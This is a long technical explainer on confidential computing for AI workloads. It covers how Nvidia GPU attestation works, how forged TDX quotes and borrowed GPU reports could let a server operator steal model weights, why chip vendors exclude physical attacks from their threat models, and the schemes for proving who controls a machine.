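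The customer's software runs in a CVM and sends work to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-in devices. The H100's confidential mode requires a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). The threat model includes an attacker who watches or alters PCIe traffic, installs different firmware on the GPU, or moves the GPU from one CVM to another, but not one who opens the GPU's package.

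The GPU gets from power-on to an accepted report in six steps:

1. Secure boot. The GPU contains several small processors that run Nvidia's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. SEC2, a processor for security tasks, starts after that. An owner can write altered firmware to the board, but the GPU should refuse to run it.

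2. Device identity key. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into the fuses of each GPU. Nvidia also issues a certificate for this key, which chains up to Nvidia's root certificate.

3. Attestation key. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware to calculate a second key pair. Different firmware therefore gives a different attestation key. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key.

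4. Encrypted session. Nvidia's driver in the CVM and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret, using an industry protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). From this secret they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory.

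5. Report. When a verifier requests a report, the GPU signs one with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block identifies the driver and firmware versions.

6. Check. A verifier program in the CVM follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected measurements and compares it with the report. If everything matches, the CVM's software can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

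A customer who relies on the verifier in the CVM receives only its conclusion. The customer can instead ask for evidence signed by Nvidia. The security company CENSUS did this on Google Cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), using an Nvidia service that examines a GPU's report and returns a signed token with the result. CENSUS also noticed that the report does not show whether the GPU is in the ready state, so a remote customer must trust the CVM's software about that too.

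### What Nvidia leaves undocumented

Nvidia publishes overviews of the system, but Gu and colleagues found that the precise functions of its security processors are largely undocumented. Nvidia's own accounts differ on which processor produces the attestation report. It named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

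A server's administrator can normally access the GPU's memory and read many of its control registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU is supposed to block most of this access. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any would help an attacker.

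Model weights reach the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. This path matters most to a customer with a valuable model, but it is the hardest to inspect because important parts of CUDA are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetching encryption keys from the driver and inferred that it uses them to protect the weights. They could not confirm how it does so, and left the security of this path as unknown.

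Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in the parts they could observe. When the driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor, it encrypts the commands but leaves their headers readable in the staging buffer. The headers include pointers that determine which command the GPU reads next. An attacker who controls the server could change these pointers and might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Timing also revealed some information about the size of large transfers. Gu and colleagues reported these problems to Nvidia. None of the problems exposed a customer's weights or a signing key.

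### What connects the GPU to the CVM

None of the report fields that Gu and colleagues describe identifies a processor or a CVM. According to CENSUS, the report covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver's own code. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session and still obtain a valid GPU report. Gu and colleagues used an altered driver to study the GPU, which shows that the GPU works with one.

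The customer has to get assurance about the driver from the processor's attestation. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of CVMs, calls the processor the trust anchor for attestation. CENSUS's test shows how this works in practice. A service that combined the two attestations did not yet work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS connected them by hand:

1. The CVM creates a certificate for itself. It puts a hash of the certificate in its TDX quote, together with a random number from the customer.
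2. The customer checks the quote, and concludes that the certificate belongs to a CVM running the expected software.
3. The customer opens an encrypted connection to the holder of that certificate, and asks for a GPU attestation.
4. The software in the CVM checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, has it attested, and returns Nvidia's signed token.
5. The customer checks the token, then uploads the workload over the same connection.

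The certificate links the TDX quote to the encrypted connection, but nothing in the GPU's evidence links that evidence to the certificate. The customer believes that the token describes the CVM's own GPU because the expected software would not return any other token. This is reasonable if the quote is genuine, but an operator who forged the quote holds the certificate's private key and can send any valid token over the connection.

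Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit that Chuang and colleagues attacked with forged TDX quotes, describes a stronger connection in *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*. There, the GPU receives confirmation over SPDM that it is talking to an attested TEE on the processor. Gu and colleagues describe no such check. In their account, the driver starts the session and verifies the GPU, while the GPU only responds. Even if the GPU did check the processor, the customer couldn't tell which processor it had checked unless the GPU's report identified it.

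### How the dstack demonstration worked

Chuang and colleagues showed they could use an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They combined it with a TDX quote forged using a stolen Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The two dstack applications, the notebook host and the chatbot front end, then passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

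Applied to the customer with a valuable model, a relay would go like this:

1. The operator runs the customer's software on an ordinary machine, where they can read its memory. They forge a TDX quote that contains the expected measurement and a public key of their own.
2. The customer asks for a GPU report that includes a fresh random number.
3. The operator forwards the number to a second computer, which has a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode.
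4. That GPU signs a report containing the number, and the operator passes the report to the customer.
5. The customer finds a TDX quote with Intel's highest rating, a GPU certificate from Nvidia, the expected firmware and the right random number. The customer encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the quote and sends it.
6. The operator decrypts the weights and runs the model on any GPU, with confidential mode off.

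The random number shows that a GPU signed the report after the customer's request, but not where that GPU is or what it is connected to. The operator could get the report without attacking the second computer, by renting a CVM with a confidential GPU from a cloud provider and requesting the report as its legitimate user. The GPU's report does not cover the software in that CVM, so the software could be a small program that only forwards requests.

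If the customer relies on the verifier inside the CVM, the operator can forge the quote, skip the GPU check and report that it succeeded, all without a second GPU. The operator needs a borrowed report only when the customer, or a service the customer trusts, checks the GPU's evidence separately.

The borrowed GPU has to be available when the customer asks for a report, but can do other work the rest of the time. More frequent requests would therefore add little to the operator's costs. Faking a large number of GPUs is harder. The certificate for the device identity key is unique to one GPU, so a customer who records these certificates would notice the same GPU in several supposed servers. To pass as the owner of a hundred protected GPUs, the operator would need access to a hundred real ones. (This would also matter for proposals to use GPU reports to check rules on AI.)

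An operator with a genuine GPU in their own server could probably steal the weights without a relay. They would forge the TDX quote as before, then run Nvidia's driver outside a TEE and open an encrypted session with the local GPU. The session keys would be in memory that the operator can read. According to Phala, the H100's driver expects to run in a TEE, but the kernel driver's source code is public, so the operator might be able to remove any check that enforces this. The customer would receive a true report about the right GPU, but the operator could decrypt everything sent to the GPU.

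Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the relay only with TDX. On older AMD servers, Battering RAM might allow a similar relay without a stolen signing key, because it lets an altered virtual machine attest as the original. The altered machine could then return a report from someone else's GPU.

### What the attack did not break

Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU's attestation report without extracting an Nvidia key or opening a GPU. The report had a valid signature and accurately described the GPU that signed it. Revoking that GPU's certificate would not fix the problem, because it would disable a properly working GPU and the operator could borrow another. Intel would have to revoke the stolen PCK to stop the forgeries.

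A memory interposer would not reach Nvidia's keys. Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can access the device identity key, and that the GPU derives the attestation key itself. The GPU's main memory is also in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would need a flaw in the GPU's firmware, signals that leak from the chip, or a way to open the package without destroying it.

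Researchers have found other weaknesses in Nvidia GPUs. Gu and colleagues list attacks that use electromagnetic emissions, shared caches and flaws in the separation between users of one GPU. Most assume that the attacker and the victim share direct access to the GPU. In 2026, the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* described GPUBreach, an attack on GPU memory that can give the attacker control of the whole computer. These attacks target computations and memory rather than the key that identifies the GPU, but they are a reason for caution about that key's security, particularly since so much of the system around it is undocumented.

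### Encryption between GPUs and inside the package

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. The first software releases for the H100 allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several, but Gu and colleagues report that it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance. Someone who could tap the connections between H100s might read parts of a model or its data.

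Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt NVLink traffic. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from confidential mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Serving a large language model was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypting traffic between GPUs. The slowdown in serving is small enough that performance is no longer a strong argument against turning the protection on, although badly configured software ran 30 to 40% slower.

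NVLink encryption would not stop a relay, because the operator never sends the customer's data to the borrowed GPU. The server in these tests had a Xeon 6 processor, from a family that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. The newest GPUs can therefore still depend on a processor whose owner could steal its attestation key.

Sources disagree on whether the H100 also encrypts its own memory, which consists of stacks of chips next to the GPU's processor, inside the same package. *C8s* states that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts this memory, without distinguishing between GPU generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the H100 leaves it unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds encryption. The claim about the H100 agrees with Gu and colleagues, who write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU uses them.

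None of these accounts contradicts the claim that Blackwell encrypts its memory, but the evidence for it is thin. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also state that data is encrypted in GPU memory, but they took the security guarantees as given and tested only performance. Memory encryption isn't among the four sources of overhead they analyse, but it could still be present, since a circuit in the path to memory might have little measurable effect. Because none of this tests the encryption itself, a cautious customer should assume that only the package protects the data.

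| Where the data is | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, between CVM and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, still through staging buffers in June 2026 |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Memory inside the GPU package | Sources conflict; probably not encrypted | Reportedly encrypted, but untested |

Memory encryption matters if an attacker opens the package and taps the connections inside, but it doesn't prevent relaying, because the operator obtains the weights before they reach any GPU's protected memory.

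### Whether trusted device connections would stop a relay

Staging buffers slow down transfers, and designs that depend on them can easily leave data exposed, as the readable command headers show. Chip makers plan to replace these buffers with a direct connection, in which a CVM lets an approved device read and write the CVM's private memory. An industry protocol, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), governs how the CVM accepts and releases the device. Intel's version of this technology is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

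According to Gu and colleagues, the server first requests the device's identity through SPDM. A trusted component on the processor's side checks the device's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the CVM. If the CVM accepts the device, the processor lets it access the CVM's private memory, and hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe traffic between the processor and the device.

This was not yet available for Nvidia GPUs in early 2026. Linux gained initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February, but Nvidia's driver release notes still listed only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell server still used staging buffers in June, even with a newer driver.

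Trusted device connections should make it harder for a hostile hypervisor to substitute another device, and should expose less information on the PCIe link. They would not stop a relay by someone who has stolen a PCK, because the checks happen on the processor's side and a remote customer learns the result through the processor's attestation. An attacker with that key can forge an attestation that a CVM has accepted a GPU through TDX Connect when neither the CVM nor the connection exists, then borrow a report from a GPU that is connected to another machine through TDX Connect.

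Even if the hardware protected the PCIe link perfectly, the data would still pass through the server's main memory, where the processor encrypts it deterministically. An owner with an interposer could therefore still attack secrets in a genuine CVM.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are working on a common format for the combined result of TDX and GPU attestation. The draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, advises customers to release secrets only if all the components are trusted and cryptographically bound to each other. An optional field records whether the components are "provably bound" as true, false or unknown. Another field records the purpose of a GPU report, so that a customer can reject a report from a GPU in the wrong mode.

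The draft by Kostal and colleagues defines how to record that the parts are bound, but leaves the method of proving it to the verifier. If the proof relies on what software in the CVM reports, a forged quote defeats it. The purpose field would not help either, since a forger can borrow a report from a GPU in the required mode. The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after attestation and requires the system to block any attempt to add one.

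A stronger design might have the GPU check the processor's attestation and put the processor's Chip ID in its own signed report. The customer could then compare this Chip ID with the one in the TDX quote and reject the report if they differed. This would block the simplest relays. But an operator with a stolen PCK could give the GPU a forged quote, and the GPU's report would then contain the Chip ID of the processor whose key was stolen. If only trusted hardware could pass the quote to the GPU, the operator could no longer use a rented cloud GPU and would need one in a machine they control. They could then impersonate the processor to that GPU, share its session keys and read everything the customer sends.

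## Why chip vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD consider the 2025 attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Years earlier, both had published documents promising to protect the contents of a stolen memory module, but promising no protection against someone who manipulates the memory bus of a running server. Stronger protection would slow the system and use more memory, and the vendors expect data centres to keep attackers away from the hardware. This reasoning works fairly well for a server at a large cloud provider, but it fails when the customer needs protection from the company guarding the server.

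### What the vendors' documents promise

AMD set out its threat model for SEV-SNP in a January 2020 white paper, *AMD SEV-SNP: Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More*. Two of the 19 threats in its table are physical. AMD expects its encryption to block the first, cold boot. It puts the second, manipulation of the memory bus while a virtual machine is running, out of scope because such attacks "are very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". Attackers still need local access, but the 2025 teams spent only $50 to $1,000 on equipment.

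The table has no row for an attacker who only listens to the bus. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail still cites the table as the basis for excluding the attack, even though TEE.fail changes nothing in memory. AMD probably meant to exclude every live attack on the bus, but a customer reading the table in 2020 would not have found listening ruled out.

Intel was more precise. According to the footnote in Johnson and colleagues' 2021 paper, the encryption protects only against an adversary who sees the ciphertext once, which excludes anyone who keeps reading it from a running server. Intel cited the paper in its response to WireTap and Battering RAM. It had therefore disclosed the weakness four years before the attacks, though in a footnote that few customers are likely to have read.

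Arm's security model for its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) sets a minimum level of memory protection for deployments that treat physical attacks as out of scope (Arm, 2021). The encryption must depend on the memory location and change at each restart, but it may repeat ciphertext when a program writes the same value to the same location. Companies that build chips from Arm's designs can add integrity and freshness protection if they accept slower performance and less usable memory. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) excludes even cold boot attacks, although the minimum encryption should make a stolen memory module hard to read.

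Of the chip vendors, Nvidia promises the most protection against physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among the company's goals and explains that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory must not leak data or code. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining them. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the GPU's package to probe the connections inside, which carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

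Nvidia's claim is well founded for PCIe. The encryption mixes a changing value into each message, so identical messages look different on the wire, and the receiver rejects any message that an attacker records and resends. Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from it. But they leave protecting the server's main memory to the CPU vendors, whose encryption does produce repeated ciphertext. Nvidia's stated goal for DDR memory therefore depends on Intel and AMD, and neither promises to meet it.

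| System | Reading memory after power-off | Listening to the bus | Tampering on the bus | Opening the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server SGX | Protected | Excluded | Excluded, though an optional authentication code on newer chips helps | Not addressed in the 2021 paper |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Protected | Not in the threat table, but AMD treats it as excluded | Excluded | Not in the threat table |
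| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Main memory left to the CPU vendor | PCIe protected; main memory left to the CPU vendor | PCIe protected; main memory left to the CPU vendor | Excluded |
| Arm CCA, minimum level | Encrypted, but Li and colleagues exclude it | Excluded; chip makers may add protection | Excluded; chip makers may add protection | Excluded |

### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Many companies use the catalogue to decide what to fix, so their security teams could easily miss a weakness that has no entry. When TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, Intel said its position had not changed. AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail, and gave the Battering RAM team the same answer.

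The position looked much the same in 2026. In April, AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail still listed no revisions since October. In June, Asad and colleagues at Confidential.ai described physical attacks as "architectural exclusions rather than gaps to be closed in a future version". They argue that the recent attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the threat model. The attacks do confirm that AMD's warning was accurate, but they are hardly evidence that customers can accept the exclusion.

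AMD has also made an exception for BadRAM, an attack that required physical access to a memory module. It responded with a firmware check for aliases. According to Asad and colleagues, attestation now reports whether the check has finished, so a customer can require it. They see this as AMD narrowing its exclusion of physical attacks.

Intel makes a similar exception for servers with more than one processor. The link between the processors runs outside their packages, where someone could tap it. Johnson and colleagues list eavesdropping, tampering and replay as threats to this link, and describe an encryption scheme that protects against all three. The scheme uses a counter, which adds little overhead on a link because the two ends only have to keep their counts in step. Memory would need a stored counter for every line.

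Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* requires Arm's most privileged firmware to run from on-chip memory, where an attacker on the memory bus cannot reach it. The firmware is small enough to fit there, but a customer's virtual machine is too large.

All these protections were cheap to add, which suggests that the vendors exclude physical attacks mainly because of cost, rather than because they think chips shouldn't have to protect against someone with physical access.

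### The case for the exclusion

The strongest argument for excluding physical attacks is that stronger memory protection would burden everyone, including customers who have no reason to fear such an attack. Johnson and colleagues point out that SGX's old integrity tree slowed customers' programs and reduced the memory available to the server's owner.

Locks and guards are also a cheaper defence, because one set of doors, cameras and staff checks can protect thousands of servers in a data centre. Rob Stubbs, in a comment on Schneier's post about TEE.fail, argues that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against every physical threat. This would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, sealed devices that store cryptographic keys. He sees the main benefits of TEEs as protecting data from malicious code on the same machine and letting customers check what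 is running.

Many customers probably worry most about software. AMD's white paper says they may want protection from the cloud administrator and from bugs in the provider's infrastructure. A flaw in a widely used hypervisor can let someone attack thousands of servers from another country, while an attack with an interposer requires visiting each server in person. For most businesses, a TEE that stops only remote attackers is still worth having.

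However, the cost argument is a better reason to make stronger protection optional than to leave it out. A customer with a very valuable model might accept a slower server, but no current Intel or AMD server protects all its memory against replay. The vendors could reply that too few customers would pay for a separate chip design. That may be true, but none of the documents discussed here offers evidence for it.

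### The case against the exclusion

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers buy confidential computing because their data is on someone else's machine, and the machine's owner can always get physical access to it. If the protection does not cover physical attacks, the customer still depends on the owner's honesty.

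The exclusion leaves out several kinds of attacker besides a dishonest owner. Maintenance technicians can open servers as part of their job. A supplier can alter a memory module before delivery, or steal a processor's attestation key before selling it. A government can order a provider to give its agents access, and the provider's guards will then let them in. (The vendors do not claim that their chips would stop any of these people. They assume that someone else will.)

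A government might not need access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* called it speculative that vendors keep the root keys of the processors they sell, but Johnson and colleagues confirm that Intel stores a copy of a root key fused into each processor and uses it to derive the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). A server with several processors generates its own root key, but Intel's registration service receives a copy when the owner registers the machine. Someone who could compel Intel to hand over these keys could forge the machine's attestation without an interposer. Better memory encryption would not prevent this, so legal coercion is only partly an argument against excluding physical attacks.

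The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with what customers hear about the technology. Johnson and colleagues begin the paper in which they drop physical protection by explaining that most hardware owners would like to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us". The design they then describe requires customers to trust the owner not to tap the memory bus.

Descriptions of GPU products make similar claims. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists physical attacks among the risks to virtual machines, then presents confidential computing as a solution for processing data securely. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes sensitive AI workloads running securely "even in shared or cloud environments". A benchmark study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), goes further by defining a TEE as preventing unauthorised access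 even by "the physical hardware owner". Neither Intel nor AMD had promised this protection for servers, and TEE.fail showed that an owner with an interposer can defeat it.

The confidential-cloud provider enclaive is more candid, and its *Threat Model* puts cold boot, live probing of memory and replay out of scope. The wording closely follows the article by Li and colleagues, and even refers to "our article", so enclaive seems to have adopted Arm's exclusions without working out its own. Still, customers who read the page learn of a limit that Nvidia's general claims about cloud security leave out.

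A provider's claim that it cannot see its customers' data may be true of its administrators but not of technicians with physical access to the hardware. The provider could make the claim accurate by adding that it promises not to attack the hardware. Customers would then have to rely on that promise, though confidential computing was supposed to make such promises unnecessary.

### When it makes sense to trust half of a company

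The two sides disagree most clearly about the cloud provider. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the provider as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it houses the hardware. Whether this distinction makes sense depends on who the attacker is, inside or outside the company.

Suppose the customer with the valuable model rents a server from a large provider, and an intruder takes over the hypervisor through the internet. The intruder has full control of the server's software but can't install an interposer. An administrator who works remotely and has no pass to the building is in the same position. The TEE protects the weights from both to the extent that its software defences hold, and excluding physical attacks doesn't weaken that protection.

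A technician can install an interposer but normally lacks the administrator rights that the 2025 attacks also require. If the provider keeps the technician and administrator jobs separate, an attack needs at least two people, or one person with both physical and administrator access, so the TEE makes theft considerably harder.

The split makes sense in these cases because different people hold the two kinds of access and the company is trying to keep them apart. Customers trust the company's management to protect them from individual employees and outsiders. This protection is reasonable to want and may be all that many customers need.

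Excluding physical attacks stops making sense if the server operator's management is the attacker, or if a court or government can compel it to act. The operator can then give one team both physical and administrative access, and its locks do not protect the customer because it decides who gets in. The TEE still makes the theft more awkward, since someone has to shut down a server and install a device instead of typing a command, and more employees may notice. But the customer has no way to measure this practical obstacle.

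Asad and colleagues trust whoever hosts the running hardware, but not technicians who have physical access to hardware that is switched off. Even at an honest provider, this leaves a gap, because a technician can install an interposer while the server is off and the attack takes place after it restarts. The technician is untrusted, but the threat model excludes the attack because it assumes that the host is trusted. To close this gap, the provider would have to inspect servers after maintenance, and no attestation currently shows that it has done so.

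The provider also has to keep the two kinds of access separate for the server's entire life, because an attacker who has both even briefly can steal a PCK and then forge quotes from elsewhere.

The customer also needs to know that the server belongs to the provider they trust, because that provider's physical security does not protect a customer who is unknowingly communicating with a forger. Intel suggests that owners identify their platform certificates during attestation, so that customers can tell whose physical security they depend on.

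At a small operator, software administration and physical access may never have been separate, because one person can run the hypervisor and also have the keys to the server room. A regulator would have the same problem if it relied on attestation from chips owned by the company it was checking. By excluding physical attacks, vendors leave such a relying party's main attacker out of the threat model.

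## Proving who controls a machine and where it stands

If a server chip can't withstand someone with physical access, the customer needs to know who has that access, and ordinary attestation does not show this. The main response to the 2025 attacks has been to add evidence that an organisation vouches for the particular machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. The checks let the customer refuse any machine outside a trusted organisation's custody. An interposer still works as well as before, so the customer relies on that organisation to keep interposers away from the machines it holds.

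### Lists of approved processors

A customer can trace an attestation from an Intel or AMD server to a Chip ID, so the simplest check is to verify the attestation as usual and then look up the Chip ID in a list of approved ones. Someone the customer trusts compiles the list by recording the Chip IDs of servers in secure buildings. The lookup adds almost no work, but somebody has to update the list whenever a server arrives or leaves.

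Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* describes a version in which the cloud provider keeps the list and supplies it during attestation. The customer then has to trust the provider to list the right machines. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which customers approve individual processors they know are in secure places and release secrets only to those.

### An attacker with a key from the wrong processor

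Suppose an attacker has stolen the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of processor A, and wants to pass as processor B, which is in an approved data centre. B is on the list and A is not. The attacker writes a quote with the expected measurement and signs it with an attestation key that A's PCK has certified. The quote also needs a PCK certificate, and the attacker has three options:

1. Attach A's certificate. All the signatures are valid, but the certificate contains A's Chip ID, so the customer rejects the quote.
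2. Attach B's certificate. The Chip ID is on the list, but B's public key does not match a signature made with A's key.
3. Change the Chip ID in A's certificate to B's. Intel signed the original certificate, and its signature is not valid for the altered one.

The attacker would need B's own key, which an interposer can extract only from B. The customer must read the Chip ID from the certificate that Intel signed, because a forger can write anything in the body of the quote. On AMD, if a forger wrote B's Chip ID in the report, the customer would fetch B's certificate and the signature check would fail.

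If A is also on the list, the forged quote passes every check. The attacker can create it on a laptop in another country, and the customer will believe that the software is running on A in the approved data centre. The thief could be A's approved operator or a previous owner. The Chip ID check helps only once someone discovers the theft and removes A from the list.

(A check that stops forged processor quotes also makes it much harder to pass off a borrowed GPU report, because the relay depended on a forged quote.)

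### Certificates from the organisation that keeps the machine

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, replaces the list with certificates that any organisation can issue. The organisation checks a server's attestation evidence against the chip vendor's root certificate and extracts the Chip ID. It then publishes a certificate containing the Chip ID, signed with a key that chains up to its own root. A customer checks both certificate chains and compares the two Chip IDs. The scheme uses the Chip ID instead of the attestation key because that key changes with every security update, and the organisation would have to issue a new certificate each time.

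The customer has to trust only the chip vendor and the organisation. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for the vendor.

In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, lengthening verification by 36%. On SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds, but added only 4.5% because a remote Microsoft service did the ordinary verification. The tests ran on rented Azure and Google machines, and used an emulator for Arm's design because no hardware was available. They measured only computation, whereas an organisation would spend far more on guarding its servers and keeping accurate records of them.

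AMD has its own scheme for cloud providers, based on the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered provider. The provider requests a key for a particular server by sending the server's Chip ID and firmware versions, and AMD derives the key from the provider's seed. Once the provider installs the key, the server signs attestation reports with it instead of the chip's own key. AMD's certificate for the VLEK links the report to the provider, so the customer doesn't need to fetch or compare a separate document.

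With VLEK, the customer has to trust AMD to give each provider's keys only to that provider, and to trust the provider to protect its buildings. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation allows other kinds of organisation to use VLEK. VLEK works only with SEV-SNP, while TEE Anchor covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) is a draft by three Intel engineers that sets out a standard format for these statements.

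The scheme uses two identifiers. Each processor has a permanent one, and each server generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) when it first starts. A factory reset replaces the PIID. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the process for a cloud provider:

1. The provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. A new server generates its PIID. Intel signs a document that links the PIID to the processors in that server.
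3. The provider checks these processors against its records, then signs a POE containing the PIID and the owner's name.
4. The customer receives the PIID as part of a quote and compares it with the one in the POE. If they match, the customer learns who owns the server.

Intel does not sign POEs or say who may issue them, so the customer must decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. The signer doesn't have to be the server's owner. For example, a cloud company can sign on behalf of a client that owns the server. A customer who wants the signer and the owner to be the same has to check this separately.

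Intel's tool makes a POE valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short. The format has no way to revoke a single POE. An issuer can revoke the certificate behind a whole batch, or the owner can reset the server so that its new PIID no longer matches the old POE.

However, the PIIDs in the old PCK certificate and the old POE still match after a reset. Unless Intel revokes that certificate, a reset helps against a stolen key only if the customer knows that a newer POE has replaced the old one. A POE can include a web address for fetching a newer version, but customers don't have to use it. Resetting a second-hand server before issuing its first POE works better, because the identity that a previous owner might have stolen then has no POE.

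### Tying the CVM to a security chip

Rezabek and colleagues' Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) inside the server as a second source of attestation. The TPM is a security chip that records hashes of the software loaded at start-up and signs them with its own key. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM. DCEA then links the provider's evidence about the server to Intel's evidence about the CVM for the customer.

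The more demanding version is for a tenant who rents a whole server and runs their own hypervisor on it. According to Flashbots, it has four steps:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, host operating system and other host software, and the TPM records the results.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while these measurements match an approved configuration.
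3. The CVM puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its TDX quote.
4. The customer sends fresh random numbers and receives a TDX quote and a signed statement from the TPM. The customer checks that the quote contains the hash of the right TPM key, and that the start-up measurements in the two documents agree.

If an attacker runs a CVM in a basement and forwards TPM requests to a server in a real data centre, the CVM's quote contains the hash of the wrong key. The customer can also limit the response time, which makes a long relay easier to detect. In a simpler version for ordinary cloud customers, the provider runs the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the chip.

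These defences assume that the TDX quote is genuine. Flashbots state that they trust the processor's own root of attestation in their threat model, and a stolen PCK breaks this assumption. A forger could put the hash of an approved server's TPM key in the quote, along with whatever measurements are needed. They would still have to get that TPM to sign the customer's random number, but they might be able to do this by renting the approved server. Checking the Chip ID as well would be safer, since the forged quote would carry the Chip ID of the processor whose key was stolen. Sakurai notes that the dstack project has discussed combining the two checks.

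DCEA is slower than the schemes that only compare identifiers. Sakurai cites measurements from the DCEA paper showing that a statement takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one. TPMs have also had security flaws, including one that leaked keys without physical access. DCEA also needs the provider to give tenants access to the TPM and the measured start-up process, which some providers don't offer. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud with TDX. SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurements that the design uses.

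In return, the whole-server version also checks the hypervisor, which can attack a CVM without physical access. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a short paper with the same title as the Flashbots article, suggests that POE may be enough for a customer who has a contract with the cloud provider, and that DCEA's extra checks matter more if the operator, the company running the hypervisor and the hardware's owner don't trust each other.

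### A registry that several organisations maintain

A hosting company may be unwilling to vouch for its servers, or customers may not trust it to do so. The Proof of Cloud Alliance addresses this with a hardware registry that its members govern together. According to iExec, a member company, the others include Secret Network, Phala, Oasis, Nillion and Flashbots. (Flashbots also use "proof of cloud" as a general term for evidence that a machine is in a known provider's data centre.)

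The registry links Chip IDs to physical locations that members have verified. The basic procedure is a ceremony in which witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. zkVerify (2025) reports that members held the first one at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. Sakurai describes other forms of evidence, such as tamper-evident radio tags, and says adding a machine requires a majority vote.

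Customers have to trust the witnesses and the members who vote, rather than one company's word. Visiting machines one by one is also expensive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the witness procedure as impossible to scale, and reports that it was the only one of three planned levels in operation when the post was written, in the first half of 2026. The second level would use DCEA and the third would use continuous monitoring. The public could not yet search the registry.

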